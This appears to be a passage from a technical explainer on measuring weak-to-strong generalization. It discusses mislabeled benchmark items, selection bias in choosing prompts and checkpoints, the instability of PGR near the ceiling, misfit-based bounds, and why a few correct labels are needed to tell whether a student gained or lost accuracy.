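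A rate of 30% is plausible even when the test as a whole is fairly clean, because models "fail" on items with a wrong key by answering correctly. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for this effect:

wrong keys in the group = wrong keys in the whole test × share of wrong-key items that land in the group / share of all items that land in the group

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, 60% of those errors fall in the both-wrong group, and that group makes up 10% of the test, then 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 30% of the group's items have a wrong key.

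Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs that people have rechecked twice, and found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The share was 28% among photographs that one classifier got wrong and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Four particular models all failed on 10.8% of the photographs, close to the size of the both-wrong group in the example, and 41% of those photographs had wrong labels. ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels and an unusually high error rate, so the figures for language tasks may be much lower, but the formula applies to any test.

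Language benchmarks have the same problem. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from 15 benchmarks and found that faulty items caused more than half of the models' failures on most of them. In TabFact, which asks whether statements about tables are true, they judged 27 of 200 questions to be badly written and found that another 3 were labelled with the wrong answer. A researcher can correct a wrong label, but an ambiguous question may have no right answer and is better dropped.

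Patterns in many models' answers can help find mislabeled or subjective benchmark items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of the items its method flagged had one of these problems, compared with 3% of the rest.

Rechecking only the items that models fail saves effort but misses errors in the items they pass. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, started from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. As its authors acknowledge, this leaves the error rate of the whole set unknown. When items are split four ways by which of two models is right, this kind of check would miss "both right" items where the models and the key share a mistake. Where the two models disagree on a yes-no item, a wrong key marks the wrong model as correct.

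A better check draws a random sample from all four groups and hides both the group and the models' answers from the person checking. Zhong and colleagues checked a mix of flagged and ordinary items in a similar way and found wrong labels on 9% to 10% of the flagged items and 0% to 5% of the ordinary ones.

### Choosing prompts and checkpoints

Comparing prompts shows how much the groups depend on the wording. Suppose two prompts each get 760 of the 1,000 yes-no items right and agree on 900. Each prompt then gets 50 items right that the other gets wrong, so 50 of the prior's 240 errors under either prompt depend on the wording.

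It makes sense to use several prompts, such as five, and report the student's results under each and how often each pair of prompts agrees. The researcher can also count corrections only on items the model misses under every prompt. If this reduces Student B's 20 corrections to 8, the model could already answer the other 12 under at least one prompt.

The stricter count is likely to further raise the share of items with wrong keys. Guo made the ImageNet test stricter by requiring a classifier to fail on more views of the same photograph. Each time this halved the number of remaining photographs, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.5. Requiring failure under more prompts is a similar step, so the items that remain need the most careful check.

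Choosing a prompt or a checkpoint (a version of the student saved during training) by its test score also biases the measurement. For example, Burns and colleagues gained 10 to 15 points of PGR on the language tasks by using correct test labels to decide when to stop training. They describe this as cheating and use it only to study overfitting. They also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but held out their largest model and about half the language tasks.

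Selecting the student with the best score is especially risky when the group of items is small. Suppose ten students each have a 20% chance of being right on any both-wrong item. On 100 items, the best of the ten would get about 26 right on average if their scores varied independently. Scores on the same items tend to be correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Selection can also understate the student's lead over the prior. If the researcher picks the prompt with the best test score, the prior looks better than it is. Using separate items for these choices avoids both problems. But if those items have correct labels, the student benefits from information that would be missing where weak supervision is needed. Burns and colleagues avoided this on the language tasks by selecting the checkpoints that best fit held-out weak labels.

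### PGR when the ceiling is close

PGR divides by the gap between the ceiling and the supervisor, so it magnifies any uncertainty in the student's accuracy. Cui and colleagues report a student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The gap was about 21 points, so an uncertainty of 0.9 points in accuracy became 4.2 points of PGR. With a gap of only 3 points, the same uncertainty would become 30 points of PGR.

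Suppose the supervisor scores 85%, the student 86.5% and the ceiling 88%. The PGR is 0.50, but the same 0.9-point uncertainty puts it anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. The ceiling is also uncertain. If another training run put it at 87%, the PGR would rise to 0.75 without any change in the student.

PGR is meaningless when the supervisor outperforms the ceiling. With a supervisor at 86%, a ceiling at 85% and a student at 84%, the formula gives (−2)/(−1) = 2, a very high score even though the student performs worst of the three. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in this case and leaves it blank.

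Reporting results in accuracy points avoids the division used to calculate PGR. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports how many points each student falls short of the ceiling. For its best method, the average shortfall on familiar data was −0.11 points, which means the students slightly exceeded the ceiling on average. This figure is easy to interpret however close the supervisor was to the ceiling. Researchers who also want PGR can report the median, as Burns and colleagues did, to reduce the influence of tasks with tiny gaps, but they should report the accuracies beside it.

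### Disagreement as a measure of gain

All these checks require correct answers. Without them, a researcher can still measure how much the student disagrees with its supervisor and, under some conditions, use this disagreement to calculate how much the student has improved.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for tasks with numerical answers. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, and show that

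student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's average squared error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof requires the student to choose, from a convex set of functions, the one that best fits the weak labels. A set is convex if the average of any two functions in it is also in it. Training only a linear output layer on a fixed model meets this condition. The correct function must also be in the set. The student is then the point in the set closest to the supervisor, and the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality.

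In experiments on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit. But for one set of molecules, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was often negative, which can't be a valid limit on a squared error, so the conditions did not hold exactly for that set. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit instead measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

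A student that copies its prior also disagrees with its supervisor, for a different reason. The theorem is about a student that fits the weak labels as closely as it can, while a self-trusting student fits a blend. If it fits the blend of weak label w and fixed prior p exactly, its prediction differs from the weak label by α(p − w), so

misfit = α² × average of (p − w)²

If the average squared difference between the prior and the weak labels is 8, the misfit is 2 at α = 0.5 and 8 at α = 1. This calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so raising α increases the misfit whether the prior is good or bad.

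On yes-no items too, the rate of disagreement with the supervisor doesn't show whether a student gains or loses accuracy. Student A, the pure copier, disagrees with its supervisor on 340 items and is right on 200 of them, for a net gain of 60 correct answers. If it were wrong on 200 of them instead, it would disagree just as often but lose 60.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the misfit result to cross-entropy without requiring a convex set or one that contains the correct function. But it adds a leftover term, and disagreement implies a gain only when the misfit is larger than that term. One factor in the term is the student's distance from the correct answers, so a researcher without an answer key can't generally check that the term is small.

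Their theory also suggests that more confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors, which they see as consistent with the confidence loss. In their experiments, that loss outperformed plain cross-entropy in all six comparisons on one set of chat preferences, but in only one of six on another. Confidence is no better than disagreement at distinguishing students that correct supervisor errors from those that copy their own priors, since a student can be very confident in a mistaken prior.

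### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

In November 2026, Li and Cai proved that a researcher may be unable to tell from unlabeled data alone whether training on the weak labels produced a better or worse model than the supervisor, even with unlimited questions and complete access to both models' predictions.

In their example, three numbers describe each item: u, z and v. Each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The correct answer is either ½u + v or its exact opposite:

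| Correct answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Misfit | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 |

The items, both models' predictions and the misfit are identical in the two worlds. The student differs from the supervisor only in dropping v. In the first world, v was the part of the prediction that the supervisor got exactly right, so dropping it does harm. In the second, the supervisor had v with the wrong sign, so dropping it helps.

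For a student like this one, which learns the closest fit it can represent, the gain is

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (correct answer × dropped part)

The average is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second, which gives gains of 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 2 = 3. The result of Charikar and colleagues doesn't apply to either world because the correct answer includes v, which the student can't represent. If the student could represent the correct answer, the average would be 0 and the gain would equal the misfit.

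A method that uses only unlabeled data cannot distinguish the two worlds, so in one of them it will get the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time, no matter how much data it has or how many students it trains.

### What a few correct labels restore

The missing information in this example is a single average, which the researcher can estimate from correct labels by multiplying each one by the dropped part, v. The result is always 0.5 or 1.5 in the first world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the second, so one correct label without noise is enough to tell which world is the real one.

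More labels are needed when the labels are noisy. The number grows with the variance of the noise and with the inverse square of the gain's distance from zero, so halving that distance requires about four times as many labels. One of Li and Cai's simulations measured how many labels were needed to find the sign of the gain for every supervisor with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. About 100 to 110 labels were enough when the same unknown average decided every sign, even with 256 supervisors. When the unknown averages were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

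These results are about linear learners trained with squared error, and all the experiments used synthetic data. They don't show how many labels a fine-tuned language model would need. But the ambiguity is easy to reproduce on yes-no items. If we reverse the answer key on the 340 items where Student A and its supervisor disagree, the student's gain of 60 becomes a loss of 60, even though its predictions stay the same.

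On yes-no items, only the disagreements affect the gain, so it makes sense to label those items. Student A is right on 59% of its disagreements. If that figure comes from a random sample of 100 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval is 49% to 68%, so the student may be no better than its supervisor. With a sample of 200, the interval is 52% to 66%, which is enough to establish a gain.

That gain could still come entirely from the prior. The researcher can look for corrections of mistakes that the supervisor and the prompted model share by labeling the items on which the student disagrees with both. Student B has 30 such items, and labeling them would reveal its 20 corrections and 10 new mistakes without an answer key for the other 970. Student A has none, which the researcher can see without any correct labels.
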